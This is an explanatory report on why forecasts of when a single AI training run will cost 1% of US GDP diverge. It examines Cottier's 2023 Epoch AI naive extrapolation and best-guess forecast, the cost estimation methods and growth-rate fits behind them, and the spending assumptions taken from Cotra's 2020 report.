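# Why forecasts of AI training costs diverge: continuing the trend versus assuming that growth slows

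## What is being forecast, and how far apart are the two forecasts?

A training run is the computation that turns a machine learning model from random numbers into a working system. The cost of the largest runs has climbed steeply since the early 2010s, and how long the climb can last matters for judging the pace of AI development. In January 2023 Ben Cottier, a researcher at Epoch AI, an organisation that collects data on AI trends, published *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems*. It gives two forecasts of when a single run would cost $233 billion, or 1% of US gross domestic product (GDP) in 2021. The forecast is 2032 if costs keep growing at the past rate, and 2040 in Cottier's best guess, which assumes that growth slows.

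### What a training run costs

During training, a computer feeds a model large amounts of data and gradually adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to improve that output. For the biggest models, thousands of specialised chips do this together for weeks or months. Google, for instance, used 6,144 of its own chips to train PaLM, a 2022 language model.

Cottier's forecasts cover only the final training run, the computation that produces the model a company releases. Before that run, a company pays for experiments at various scales, for synthetic data (training material that other models generate) and for models that it never releases, as Denain and Wu (2026) explain in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*. They estimate that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on research and development computing in 2024, and that the final runs of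 its released models took about a tenth of this. For MiniMax and Z.ai, two smaller Chinese developers that disclosed their computing bills when they went public in January 2026, they estimate that final runs took 22.6% and 12.3%. The MiniMax figure is uncertain, since it drops to about 12% without one family of models whose cost is hard to estimate, but with either figure, final runs took a minority of the spending at all three companies.

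Even for the final run, Cottier's estimates for Epoch AI counted only part of the cost. A company that buys chips can keep using them after a run ends, so he charged each run a share of the purchase price based on how much of the chips' working life it used, assuming they last two years. This is called the amortised cost. His basic estimates leave out electricity, which came to about a fifth of the hardware cost for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. They also leave out the switches and cables that link the chips, staff salaries, data collection and the computing needed later to serve the model to users. His best guess includes a rough allowance for electricity and networking, but none for staff or experiments.

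Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, later estimated the size of some of these items. On average, the AI chips accounted for 44% of the hardware and energy cost of a final run, the rest of the servers for 29% and the network between them for 17%. They also estimated the cost of experiments and research staff for four well-known models. Staff pay, including shares in the company, came to between 29% and 49% of the total for these models. Amortising the hardware makes a bigger difference than any of these items. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, cost about $40 million to train on the amortised basis, while the hardware used to train it cost some $800 million to buy. The forecasts are of the amortised cost, so someone who wants to know whether a start-up could enter the field needs the purchase cost instead.

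### Growth in orders of magnitude

Costs that multiply from year to year do not fit on an ordinary chart with a linear scale. Cottier's most expensive known run in 2022 cost $3.27 million and trained Minerva, a Google language model for mathematical and scientific problems. If $233 billion were drawn one metre tall, Minerva's cost would be about a seventieth of a millimetre tall (own arithmetic), and the costs of nearly all other training runs in the field's history would be similarly tiny.

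Researchers plot training costs on a logarithmic scale, where every tenfold increase takes up the same height, so the step from $1 million to $10 million is as tall as the step from $10 billion to $100 billion. A cost that multiplies by the same factor every year forms a straight line on this scale, and a steeper line means faster growth. Jaime Sevilla, Epoch AI's director, was describing such a line when he told Meyer (2024), in *The cost of training AI could soon become too much to bear*, "It's still a straight line, and it keeps pointing up." At the time, training costs were roughly tripling each year.

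That steepness is measured in orders of magnitude (OOM) a year, where one OOM is a factor of ten. A cost growing at *g* OOM a year is multiplied by 10 to the power *g* each year and doubles every 0.301/*g* years (0.301 is the base-10 logarithm of 2). At 0.2 OOM a year, the rate in Cottier's best guess, a cost is multiplied by about 1.6 each year and doubles in 18 months. At 0.3, it doubles every year. At 0.49, the rate he found in past data, it is multiplied by 3.1 each year and doubles in a little over seven months.

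Small differences between these rates compound into large differences in cost. Over ten years, growth of 0.2 OOM a year multiplies a cost by 100, growth of 0.3 by 1,000, and growth of 0.49 by nearly 80,000 (own arithmetic). The same growth can also be given in different units. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated in November 2026, lists growth in the amount of computing behind frontier language models as 5 times a year, as a doubling every 5.2 months and as 0.7 OOM a year. All three figures describe the same trend in computing, which rises faster than cost because the price of a given amount of computing keeps falling.

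### Why 1% of GDP, and who wants to know

The spending threshold comes from a draft report that Ajeya Cotra circulated in 2020 on when "transformative" AI might arrive, meaning AI that affects the world at least as profoundly as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra first estimated how much computing it would take to train such a system, and then the year in which a developer could afford that much. That year depends on progress in algorithms, the price of computing and how much anyone is willing to spend on one training run. She capped that spending at 1% of the GDP of the largest country, using past megaprojects such as the Manhattan Project as precedent. Epoch AI published a guide to the report in 2022.

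Cottier simplified Cotra's ceiling by fixing it at $233.2 billion in constant dollars, which is 1% of US GDP in 2021 ($23.32 trillion), whereas Cotra's rises as the economy grows. He acknowledged that he knew little about the true limits to spending and called the figure only an important threshold for the extent of global investment in AI. As a rough check, he compared it with the 2021 revenue of Alphabet, Google's parent company, which was $257.6 billion. A very large firm could therefore reach that sum, but he found it implausible that Alphabet would spend most of a year's revenue on a single training run. He thought somebody very plausibly might spend that much in ten or more years.

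The threshold is close to a year of NASA's spending at the height of the Apollo programme, scaled to the size of today's economy. *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025) estimates that NASA then took 0.8% of US GDP, which would be about $244 billion in today's economy, and that the Manhattan Project took 0.4% at its peak, or about $122 billion. The threshold is also nearly six times what Anthropic, one of the leading AI developers, was spending on all its computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, which Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts at an annual rate of close to $40 billion.

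The $233 billion would cover only the final training run, not the experiments leading up to it. If that run used a tenth of the developer's research computing, as OpenAI's final runs together did in 2024, the total research bill would exceed $2 trillion (own arithmetic). A run of that size might well use a larger share, which would make the total lower. Still, the estimate helps explain why Lennart Heim, a computing governance researcher whom Meyer also interviewed, said that a model costing 1% of GDP to train would need to have quite good capabilities.

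The 1% threshold is not a proven limit. Spending could level off at a tenth of it or exceed it. But growth can't continue at 0.49 OOM a year forever, because a cost that reached 1% of 2021 GDP at that pace would equal all of 2021 GDP about four years later (own arithmetic). The threshold doesn't show at what level of spending growth will slow.

People who forecast the arrival of advanced AI, as Cotra did, need to estimate future spending because it determines how much computing a developer can buy in a given year, and more computing has so far tended to produce more capable models. Spending forecasts also help show who will be able to afford a frontier model. Cottier and colleagues concluded that only the best-funded organisations will be able to pay for the largest training runs once these cost more than a billion dollars, which affects how many companies a regulator would have to watch.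 In his 2023 report, Cottier compared spending that levels off in 2027 with spending that levels off in 2043 and judged that the two had "quite different implications for AI timelines and AI governance".

### The two forecasts

Both forecasts use the same formula. Take the distance from the starting cost to the threshold in OOM, divide it by the growth rate in OOM a year, and add the result to the starting date. The inputs and results, as Epoch AI published them, are these, with 90% intervals in brackets:

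| | Naive extrapolation | Best-guess forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Starting cost | $3.27 million (Minerva) | $380 million ($55 million to $1.5 billion) |
| Starting date | mid-2022 | 2025 |
| Growth rate, OOM a year | 0.49 (0.37 to 0.56) | 0.2 (0.1 to 0.3) |
| Year in which cost passes $233 billion | 2032 (2031 to 2036) | 2040 (2033 to 2062) |

Cottier's naive extrapolation starts from Minerva, the most expensive training run he knew of, and applies the growth rate of 0.49 orders of magnitude (OOM) a year that he had estimated from 124 systems published between 2009 and 2022. On a logarithmic scale, Minerva's cost is 6.51 and the threshold is 11.37, so the cost has to grow by 4.86 OOM. That takes 9.9 years, which from the middle of 2022 leads to 2032. Epoch AI calls an extrapolation "naive" when the forecaster adds no judgement about what might change. Sevilla used the word in the same way in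 2024 for a later Epoch AI projection, in which the cost of the largest run reached $140 billion by 2030, describing it as "a naive extrapolation based on historical data, rather than an all-things-considered forecast".

Cottier intended the best guess as an all-things-considered forecast. He lowered the growth rate because he expected spending to slow, and he said he based the size of the cut partly on intuition. Before he gave more weight to Cotra's view, he had estimated 0.3 OOM a year from his own reading of the evidence, which put the threshold in 2036. At the lower rate of 0.2 OOM a year, the remaining 2.79 OOM take about 14 years, so the formula gives 2039. The published 2040 date comes from a simulation that repeatedly draws its inputs at random, and Cottier suspected that this method accounted for the extra year.

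The central dates are eight years apart. In 2032, when the naive path crosses the threshold, a run on the best-guess path costs about a twentieth as much (own arithmetic). The intervals overlap from 2033 to 2036, but the naive interval spans five years and the best-guess interval spans 29. The naive interval reflects uncertainty about how fast costs grew in the past. It makes no allowance for the possibility that the trend breaks, which is what the two forecasts disagree about, so its narrowness is not evidence that the forecast is reliable. Cottier's first attempt at calculating the best-guess interval produced nonsensical results, such as waits of 100 years, so he used a cruder method and warned that the range might be too wide.

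The two forecasts differ in starting cost as well as growth rate, and the change of starting date explains only part of the difference in cost. If Minerva's cost grows at the historical rate until the beginning of 2025, it reaches about $60 million. The best guess starts from $380 million at that point, over six times as much, because Cottier had come to think that his method put past costs too low. The higher starting cost alone would make the best guess reach the threshold sooner, but its slower growth more than offsets this, so it reaches the threshold eight years later.

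## How does the naive forecast get from past training runs to a date?

Companies seldom publish what a training run cost, so Cottier's naive extrapolation starts from his own estimates of past costs. The resulting date depends mostly on which past systems he includes in the fit, and his samples give dates from 2028 to 2047.

### From computation to dollars

Calculating a run's amortised cost directly requires the number of chips and the hours they ran, which developers often don't publish. They more often publish enough to estimate how much computation the run took. Researchers count this in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) gathered these figures for 123 systems going back to 1952 in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*. Where a publication gave no figure, they counted the operations that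 the model's design required, or multiplied the chips' running time by their speed.

For his report for Epoch AI, Cottier took a later edition of the same database, kept the 124 systems from 2009 to 2022 that had a compute estimate, and converted computation into dollars with one formula:

training cost = training compute ÷ (price-performance × utilisation × hardware life)

The part in brackets is the amount of computation that one dollar buys. Price-performance is a chip's peak speed, in FLOP per second, divided by its price. Utilisation is the fraction of that peak speed that the chips reach during training. Cottier set it at 35% for every system, midway between the 30% that an earlier Epoch AI guide recommended for large language models and the 40% it recommended for others. He set hardware life at two years of continuous running, about 63 million seconds, as Cotra had. In 2017, for example,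 a dollar bought roughly 10 billion FLOP per second of peak speed. At 35% utilisation over two years, that dollar paid for about 2.2 × 10^17 FLOP.

Both constants are rough, but an error in either one changes every cost estimate by the same factor. If chips last four years instead of two, every cost in the dataset halves and the growth rate doesn't change. Cottier therefore trusted the growth rate more than any individual cost. That reasoning fails if the true values changed over the period, for instance if developers used their chips far more efficiently in 2022 than in 2010.

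### Average chip prices and actual chip prices

Cottier estimated price-performance in two ways. Method 1 uses the average trend for graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips on which most AI models are trained. Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price performance* covers 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021 and finds that the speed a dollar buys doubled about every 2.5 years. For each system, Cottier used the trend's value at the publication date, regardless of which chips the developer had bought. This let him estimate the cost of all 124 systems, but it is unrealistic because developers buy their chips months or years before they publish, and chips improve in jumps with each release.

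Method 2 uses the speed and price of the GPU that the developer actually used. Cottier found the hardware named in only 78 of the 124 publications, and he had collected data only for Nvidia chips, so the method covers only 48 systems. This excluded many of Google's biggest models, including PaLM, because Google trained them on its own tensor processing units (TPUs).

Methods 1 and 2 give different costs for GPT-3. OpenAI used about 3 × 10^23 FLOP to train it on Nvidia's V100, a data-centre GPU. A V100 cost about $9,030, or 52 cents an hour over a two-year life, and had a peak speed of 112 trillion FLOP per second. At 35% utilisation, the run took about 2.1 million chip-hours and cost $1.1 million (own arithmetic, which agrees with Cottier's Method 2 figure). Method 1 gives $700,000 because it uses the trend line's value for mid-2020, which is more speed per dollar than the V100 offered.

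Lambda, a company that rents out GPUs, had estimated $4.6 million for the same run. It assumed utilisation of about 25%, which means more chip-hours, and priced each one at its own rental rate of $1.50. Together these two differences multiply the cost by four (own arithmetic). A rental price includes the cloud company's profit, so Cottier treated it as an upper bound on what a developer pays for computing. He pointed out that Google Cloud gave a 55% discount to customers who committed for three years, and presumably still made money.

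The gap between the two methods for GPT-3 is fairly typical, since Method 2 gives costs about twice as high as Method 1 on average. Nvidia's data-centre GPUs offered about 2.5 times less speed per dollar than the trend line, which Cottier thought was probably because Nvidia charged a large premium for them. Buyers also get faster links between chips, which matter in large training runs but don't count towards FLOP per second. Cottier considered Method 2 more accurate for the cost of a particular system.

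### Fitting the growth rate

The next step was a log-linear regression. Cottier plotted the logarithm of each cost against its publication date and calculated the straight line that best fits the points:

log₁₀(cost) = *a* + *g* × date

The slope *g* is the growth rate in OOM a year. It is 0.51 with Method 1, where the line climbs from 2 cents in June 2009 to $80,000 in July 2022, and 0.44 with Method 2.

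Cottier used the bootstrap to estimate how much a slope depends on which systems are in the dataset. A program draws 124 systems at random from the dataset of 124, returning each one before drawing the next, so some systems appear more than once and others not at all. It then fits a line to that draw. Cottier repeated this 1,000 times, took the average slope as his estimate, and used the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile as the 90% interval. In each repetition, he also multiplied every system's compute by its own random factor between a half and two to allow for errors in the compute estimates. These factors moved the ends of the interval by no more than 0.01, because independent errors in 124 systems largely cancel out.

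The intervals were 0.45 to 0.57 for Method 1, which used the average price trend, and 0.34 to 0.52 for Method 2, which used real chip prices. Method 2's lower slope comes from its smaller sample of systems, not from how Cottier priced the hardware. When he applied the average price trend to the same 48 systems, the slope was again 0.44. He then combined the two results, with about 70% of the weight on Method 1 (own arithmetic, from the published slopes), to get the 0.49 that the naive extrapolation uses.

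### Compute growth minus price growth

The same growth rate can be approximated without costing a single system. Cost is compute divided by the compute that a dollar buys, and on a logarithmic scale division becomes subtraction:

growth in cost = growth in compute − growth in price-performance

Sevilla and colleagues found that training compute grew by 0.7 OOM a year between 2010 and 2022, and the GPU trend of a doubling every 2.5 years amounts to 0.12 OOM a year. The difference is 0.58, whereas Cottier fitted 0.51 with Method 1. Most of this discrepancy is rounding. Compute doubled every 5.6 months, which is 0.65 OOM a year before rounding, and 0.65 minus 0.12 is 0.53. The remaining 0.02 is plausibly because Cottier kept systems that used unusually little compute, which Sevilla and colleagues had left out, and because his dataset ran a few months longer.

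Compute grows much faster than prices fall, so the choice of price trend hardly matters. Epoch AI found that performance per dollar doubled faster, every 2.07 years, for the GPUs typically used in machine learning research, but using that figure would lower cost growth by only about 0.02 OOM a year (own arithmetic). The choice of compute trend matters far more. In a 2022 report for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank in Washington, Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser did the same subtraction with a compute doubling time of 3.4 months, which OpenAI researchers had measured in 2018 from 15 systems. Compute then grows by 1.1 OOM a year, and subtracting 0.08 for falling prices leaves cost growth of about 1.0, twice Cottier's rate. At that rate, a single training run would cost as much as US GDP by about 2027. Lohn and Musser took this as proof that the trend was unsustainable,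 but the projection was so extreme in large part because it used a growth rate that a larger sample did not support.

### From a growth rate to a year

Minerva's training cost is 4.86 orders of magnitude (OOM) below the threshold, so costs that grow from there at 0.49 OOM a year reach it by 2032. Repeating the calculation with the two ends of the growth interval, 0.56 and 0.37 OOM a year, gives the published limits of 2031 and 2036. All three calculations hold the starting cost fixed at $3.27 million. That figure comes from Method 1 because Google trained Minerva on TPUs.

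The calculation also applies a growth rate for notable systems in general, 0.49, to the most expensive system. A system could enter the database by collecting more than 1,000 citations, advancing the state of the art or having historical importance, and many of those that did were cheap to train. Minerva cost about 40 times as much as the fitted line gives for its date (own arithmetic). The extrapolation is reasonable only if the record cost stays about the same distance above the average, and Cottier had some reason in his data to doubt that it would.

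### Which past trend?

Cottier fitted a separate line to 25 "large-scale" systems published since October 2015. Their costs grew by only 0.2 OOM a year, which takes Minerva to the threshold in 2047, with an interval from 2035 to 2071. This is also a naive extrapolation, and yet its date is seven years later than his best guess. He ran the regression on several other slices of the data as well:

| Sample | Systems | Growth rate, OOM a year (90% interval) | Year in which Minerva's cost would reach $233 billion |
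|---|---|---|---|
| Method 1, 2009 to 2022 | 124 | 0.51 (0.45 to 0.57) | 2032 |
| Method 1, 2009 to August 2015 | 23 | 0.55 (0.34 to 0.75) | 2031 |
| Method 1, September 2015 to 2022 | 101 | 0.44 (0.27 to 0.61) | 2034 |
| Method 1, 20 October 2017 to 2022 | 83 | 0.58 (0.35 to 0.80) | 2031 |
| Method 2, 2009 to 2022 | 48 | 0.44 (0.34 to 0.52) | 2034 |
| Method 2, 2009 to August 2015 | 9 | 0.84 (0.61 to 1.14) | 2028 |
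| Method 2, September 2015 to 2022 | 39 | 0.35 (0.14 to 0.55) | 2036 |
| Method 1, large-scale systems only | 25 | 0.2 (0.1 to 0.4) | 2047 |

The growth rates and the 2047 date are from Cottier's report for Epoch AI. The other years are this report's calculations using his formula, rounded to the nearest year as in his report. The 2028 date deserves little weight because it is based on only nine systems. With Method 1 and all types of system, the choice of period changes the date by at most about three years.

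AlphaGo causes much of that movement. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, built this series of Go-playing programs between 2015 and 2017, and each of the four main versions was the most expensive system of its time in Cottier's estimates. The last, AlphaGo Zero, cost $1.5 million by Method 1, nearly 5,000 times the trend line's value at that date, and no system cost more for about four years. A very high point near the start of a period raises that end of the fitted line and flattens the slope, while the same point near the middle mostly raises the whole line. The slope is 0.44 for a period that starts in September 2015, with AlphaGo in its early part, and 0.58 for one that starts in late October 2017, just after AlphaGo Zero appeared.

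Among the large-scale systems, AlphaGo has even more influence, because there are only 25 of them and all appeared after September 2015. From AlphaGo Zero to Minerva, the record cost rose by just 0.07 OOM a year (own arithmetic). AlphaGo Zero's cost is also uncertain. Cottier estimated it at $1.5 million, an outside estimate at cloud prices came to $35 million, and Cottier and colleagues later put it at $600,000.

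The way researchers selected the large-scale systems also matters. Sevilla and colleagues first picked them by eye, choosing those that seemed to break away from the rest after 2015. They then looked for a numerical rule to reproduce their choice. A system counted as large-scale if the logarithm of its compute was at least 0.76 standard deviations above the average for systems published within two years of it. Cottier added five newer models, again by eye. Sevilla and colleagues said they were not confident in the distinction, and that the slower growth of these systems might be noise. According to Epoch AI's summary of their paper, *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* (2022), other thresholds gave much the same trend. But all of those thresholds were distances above the average, and Cottier and colleagues later found that this type of rule leaves out many earlier models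 and gives a flatter cost trend than other selection methods.

The slow trend also can't continue for long alongside the fast one. If both fitted lines continue to 2030, the average notable system will cost $500 million and the average large-scale system $80 million, although large-scale systems are by definition well above average. Cottier noticed this and attributed it mainly to the early outliers, but still took the result as evidence that spending on the biggest runs was growing more slowly than spending in general. The year 2047 is even less reliable because he rounded the growth rate. In a footnote he gave a more precise figure of 0.24, which leads to 2043 (own arithmetic), so rounding accounts for about four of the 15 years between the two naive dates.

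Epoch AI dropped the old rule in its 2024 update, *Training compute of frontier AI models*, which has about three times as many compute estimates. The update counts a model as "frontier" if it was among the ten most compute-intensive models when it came out. On the same data, from 2010 to May 2024, the compute of top models grew by a factor of 3.7 a year under the old rule and 5.3 under the new one, compared with 4.1 for notable models in general. Whether the compute of leading models grew faster or slower than average therefore depends on how a researcher defines them.

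Even with the new rule, the growth rate depends on whether AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero are included. Frontier compute grew by a factor of 4.2 a year after about 2018 if they are left out, and the best fit gives 3.3 if they are kept. After subtracting 0.12 orders of magnitude a year for falling prices, extrapolating from Minerva at these rates reaches the threshold in 2032 and 2035 respectively (own arithmetic). Epoch AI preferred to leave the two systems out because most of their training compute went on simulating games to generate data, which makes them poor examples of modern machine learning. Cottier had kept them because he expected the first transformative systems to be among the most expensive ever trained, and AlphaGo is a precedent for such spending. His argument is a better reason to expect occasional runs far above the trend than to let two systems from 2017 determine the slope.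 Without them, recent growth at the frontier is about the same as growth in general, which makes it more defensible to apply the general rate to Minerva.

### The 2024 cost estimates

The 2024 paper by Cottier and colleagues applies the top-ten rule from the start and estimates the cost of training 45 frontier models published between October 2015 and the end of 2023. Its main approach adds the energy bill to the amortised price of the chips, servers and network. It assumes that hardware loses value at the pace at which newer chips improve, 0.14 OOM a year, rather than over a fixed two-year life, so the cost of a run includes roughly 30% of the hardware's value for each year of use. The cloud approach multiplies the chip-hours by a historical rental price. A third approach includes experiments and staff but covers only four models, too few for a trend.

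With the main approach, the cost of training a frontier model grew by a factor of 2.4 a year from 2016, or about 0.38 orders of magnitude a year. Costs estimated from cloud prices were twice as high on average but grew at nearly the same rate, by a factor of 2.6 a year. The growth rate also changed little when the team assumed that hardware lost value faster or slower, or selected the top three, five or twenty models instead of the top ten.

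Leaving out models trained on TPUs did change the estimated growth in cost, to 2.9 times a year. Google doesn't sell TPUs, so the team had to estimate what each chip cost the company, and arrived at about $5,000 for every generation. Uncertainty about that figure may explain the difference, but so may the removal of the AlphaGo systems, which Google trained on TPUs. The subtraction rule also suggests that AlphaGo may be making the slope flatter than it would otherwise be. Frontier compute growth including AlphaGo is 3.3 times a year, or 0.52 OOM. Subtracting 0.14 for better chips leaves 0.38, exactly the growth in cost that the paper reports (own arithmetic). This is only a hint, because the periods don't match perfectly.

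The paper gives two intervals around 2.4. Its abstract has 2.0 to 3.1, as does *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024), a summary on Epoch AI's website. Its conclusion has 2.0 to 2.9. The ranges differ because the first is a 95% interval and the second a 90% interval. The 2023 forecast used 90% intervals throughout, so it should be compared with the second range, which is 0.30 to 0.46 OOM a year. This overlaps with the earlier 0.37 to 0.56 but is somewhat lower.

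Cottier and colleagues started from GPT-4's $40 million cost and projected that, with growth of 2.4 times a year, the largest training run would cost more than $1 billion by 2027. This is consistent with the 3.7 years that a 25-fold increase would take at that rate, counting from GPT-4's release in March 2023 (own arithmetic). The paper does not extend the trend to 1% of GDP, but doing so gives 2033, with a range from 2031 to 2036 (own arithmetic, ignoring inflation between 2021 and 2023). The new estimate is within a year of the original naive date because its much higher starting cost offsets its slower growth. Epoch AI has since raised its growth figure to about 3.5 times a year.

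### What the interval leaves out

A range of 2031 to 2036 looks precise for a forecast that multiplies the starting cost by more than 70,000. The range is narrow because the bootstrap measures how much the slope would change if the database had contained a somewhat different set of systems from the same years. With 124 systems spread over 13 years, the slope would not change much. More data would make the range even narrower.

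Each of those 1,000 repetitions fits a single straight line, so the interval doesn't allow for a break in the trend. It also doesn't account for the choice of which systems to include, so the slope for large-scale systems, 0.2, can lie far outside the interval of 0.37 to 0.56 that Cottier calculated from largely the same data. The interval also leaves out errors that affect many systems from the same years in the same direction, because the random factors vary independently from one system to the next.

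The growth rate of training compute has changed before. Between 1952 and 2009, compute grew by 0.2 orders of magnitude a year, according to Sevilla and colleagues, with a 95% interval of 0.1 to 0.2. A forecaster extending that trend in 2009 would have had 57 years of data and a narrow interval, but would have been badly wrong, because growth was 0.7 orders of magnitude a year from about 2010. Epoch AI found that growth at the frontier later slowed, around 2018. It compared a straight line through the compute of frontier models with lines that could bend or jump once, using a score that penalises extra complexity. The lines with a break scored better in every bootstrap sample, though the exact date and size of the break depended on modelling choices, including how to treat AlphaGo.

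A future break of similar size would move the date by more than the published interval allows. If costs start at Minerva's level and grow by 0.49 OOM a year until the start of 2027 and by 0.2 OOM a year after that, they reach $233 billion in 2040 instead of 2032. That is four years after the upper end of the naive range (own arithmetic).

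## How does the best-guess forecast arrive at slower growth?

Cottier's best-guess forecast assumes that the cost of the largest training run grows at the historical rate until the start of 2025 and at 0.2 orders of magnitude (OOM) a year after that. His data ended in 2022, so the slowdown is a judgement about the future. He explained it in an appendix to his report for Epoch AI, and in a second appendix he explained why he also raised the starting cost. Much of his reasoning about growth comes from Cotra's 2020 report.

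### Cotra's model of spending

Cotra estimated the most that any developer would pay for a single training run in a given year. She expected this amount to grow at close to the existing trend up to 2025. The most expensive published run she knew of had trained AlphaStar, a DeepMind program that plays the video game StarCraft II, for about $1 million, and she thought that unpublished runs might have cost $2 million to $8 million. She expected the most expensive run to cost $1 billion in 2025. Rising to $1 billion in five years from a starting cost between $2 million and $8 million requires growth of 0.42 to 0.54 OOM a year (own arithmetic), close to the 0.49 that Cottier later found.

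After 2025, spending in her model doubles only every two years, or 0.15 OOM a year. She reasoned, in a passage Cottier quotes, that beyond about $1 billion a run, "raising money and justifying further spending would become noticeably more difficult", even for well-resourced labs. She worked out the rate backwards from what a run might cost by 2040. The big technology companies each had around $100 billion in cash and could perhaps borrow several hundred billion more, so a run costing in the low hundreds of billions seemed possible by then. To reach that level from $1 billion, spending has to double about every two years.

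Her figures don't quite agree. Doubling every two years from $1 billion gives $181 billion in 2040, but her text says $100 billion. Her spreadsheet at one point used a doubling time of 2.5 years, which gives $64 billion (own arithmetic). Cottier noticed the 2.5-year figure but used the two years in the text, assuming the spreadsheet had changed later.

The last part of the model is the cap. Cotra took the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme as evidence that a government could spend about 0.75% of GDP on a project for around four years. She raised this to 1% for five years because transformative AI would be worth more. This adds up to 5% of one year's GDP. She also assumed that a whole project costs five times as much as its final training run, so the final run could cost up to 1% of one year's GDP. Her cap grows with the economy, at about 3% a year. If Cottier's threshold rose in the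 same way, his best-guess date would be about a year later (own arithmetic).

### From 0.39 to 0.2

Cottier asked which constant growth rate would best predict the cost of the final training run of a transformative AI system. Cotra explained in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), that she counts AI as transformative if it makes the economy grow ten times faster. Cottier's rate is therefore an average over the years until such a system exists, not a forecast for any particular year.

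He combined his two historical trends, 0.49 OOM a year for all systems and 0.2 for large-scale systems, in a weighted mixture with an average of 0.39 and a 90% interval from 0.13 to 0.55. He doesn't give the weights, but an average of 0.39 implies a weight of roughly 60% for the all-systems trend (own arithmetic). That is a little odd, because he wrote elsewhere in the report that the large-scale trend is more informative about the long-term limits on cost. The mixture also depends on the AlphaGo systems, because the large-scale trend does.

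Cottier then checked whether 0.39 was plausible. Starting from Minerva's estimated cost in 2023, growth of 0.39 OOM a year would bring the cost to $200 billion, his rounded spending threshold, in about 12 years, or 2035. He compared that sum with Alphabet's revenue and relied on a "very rough intuitive sense" of what a company might reasonably spend as AI improves and earns more. He thought the chance of a single run costing $200 billion by 2035 was more than 10%, but not more than 50%. He concluded that his best guess had to be below 0.4, because 2035 was too early to be the middle forecast and 0.39 was therefore too fast to be the middle growth rate.

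The logic is sound, but the check gives only an upper limit on growth, and that limit depends on the starting cost. Cottier started from Minerva's $3.27 million, although he thought his method underestimated such costs by about a factor of four. If costs start from the $380 million he adopted for 2025, they reach the threshold in 2032 at a growth rate of 0.39, and before 2035 at any rate above 0.28 (own arithmetic). His view of what was plausible by 2035 therefore supports a bigger cut to the growth rate than he inferred from it. It still doesn't establish 0.2 specifically, since a rate of 0.25 would also pass the check.

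Two arguments from other people persuaded Cottier to lower the growth rate from 0.39. Cotra argued that growth would slow after 2025, and Lohn and Musser argued that spending on a training run can't plausibly approach US GDP by 2030, though they were extrapolating a rate more than twice as high as 0.39. Cottier cut the rate by 25%, to 0.29, which he rounded to 0.3. He also made a second version with a 50% cut, which rounds to 0.2. He wrote that the size of the cut came entirely from his intuition about how much to adjust, "rather than a principled calculation".

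Each step down from 0.49 has a stated reason that a reader can dispute. For instance, someone who distrusts the large-scale trend can leave it out and apply the 50% cut directly to 0.49. The rate is then about 0.25, and the formula gives 2036 instead of 2039 (own arithmetic). Cottier also arguably counted the slowdown twice, since he mixed in a trend that was already slow and then cut the result because he expected growth to slow. But the appendix gives no reason why the cut should be 50% rather than 35%, which would give 2036, or 65%, which would give 2045 (own arithmetic).

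The interval around 0.2 is also narrower than this reasoning justifies. Cottier scaled its ends by the same factor as the average, so halving the rate also halved the interval's width. Guessing the size of the cut adds uncertainty, which should have widened the interval. The resulting interval runs from 0.1 to 0.3, entirely below his interval for past growth, which starts at 0.37. Taken literally, this implies less than a 5% chance that future growth will match even a low estimate of past growth.

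When Cottier shared the Epoch AI report on the Effective Altruism Forum, he said that further arguments and evidence could easily change his estimates significantly. The first version of the summary gave only his best guess for the growth rate. On 9 February 2023 he revised it to give the years in which costs would reach the threshold under different assumptions. He also removed the extrapolated lines from the charts of past costs so that readers wouldn't mistake them for reliable predictions.

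### Independent impression and all-things-considered view

Cottier published two versions of the forecast, an "independent impression" and an "all-things-considered view". The independent impression is what he concluded from the evidence and arguments, including other people's arguments. The all-things-considered view, which is his published best guess, also gives weight to what other people believe, even where their arguments had not fully persuaded him.

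| | Independent impression | All-things-considered view |
|---|---|---|
| Cut to the mixed growth rate of 0.39 | 25% | 50% |
| Growth rate, OOM a year | 0.3 (0.1 to 0.4) | 0.2 (0.1 to 0.3) |
| Starting cost in 2025 | $200 million ($29 million to $800 million) | $380 million ($55 million to $1.5 billion) |
| Year in which cost passes $233 billion | 2036 (2032 to 2065) | 2040 (2033 to 2062) |

The ranges of years are wide partly because of how Cottier calculated them. The formula gives a date within a year of 2062 with the slowest growth and the lowest starting cost, and within a year of 2033 with the fastest growth and the highest starting cost (own arithmetic). Each of those values is unlikely by itself, and each combination is even less likely unless growth and starting cost tend to be high or low together.

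Cotra was the other person whose belief counted toward the growth rate. Deferring to her was reasonable in early 2023. She had studied spending in more detail than Cottier had, and her report was influential. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a later essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, calls it the landmark forecast of its period, even though the essay finds her main prediction for the arrival of advanced AI no longer plausible. But her work enters Cottier's growth rate in three places. She supplied the spending ceiling for his plausibility check, her argument for a slowdown helped lower his independent impression, and her belief in that slowdown lowered the rate again in the all-things-considered view.

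This makes it hard to treat the two forecasts as separate evidence. If spending starts at Cotra's $1 billion in 2025 and doubles every two years, it passes $233 billion in about 2041 (own arithmetic, ignoring the flattening as spending nears her cap). Cottier's best guess for reaching that sum is 2040. The dates are close partly because Cotra chose her doubling time so that a run would cost about that much by about 2040, and Cottier then moved his growth rate towards hers. Some of the match is also luck, because he starts from a lower cost and assumes faster growth. For averaging the two forecasts, Cottier's independent impression is a better choice than his best guess, because it at least leaves out his last adjustment towards her rate.

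The best guess also depends on whom one defers to. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* compares Cotra's assumptions with forecasts from a 2022 tournament whose participants included superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records. The superforecasters' median forecast was that the most expensive training run would cost $35 million by the end of 2024, and their later forecasts imply that spending would then double every 8.4 years. Deferring to them would have produced a very different best guess, because on that path no run would cost $233 billion until the 2130s (own arithmetic).

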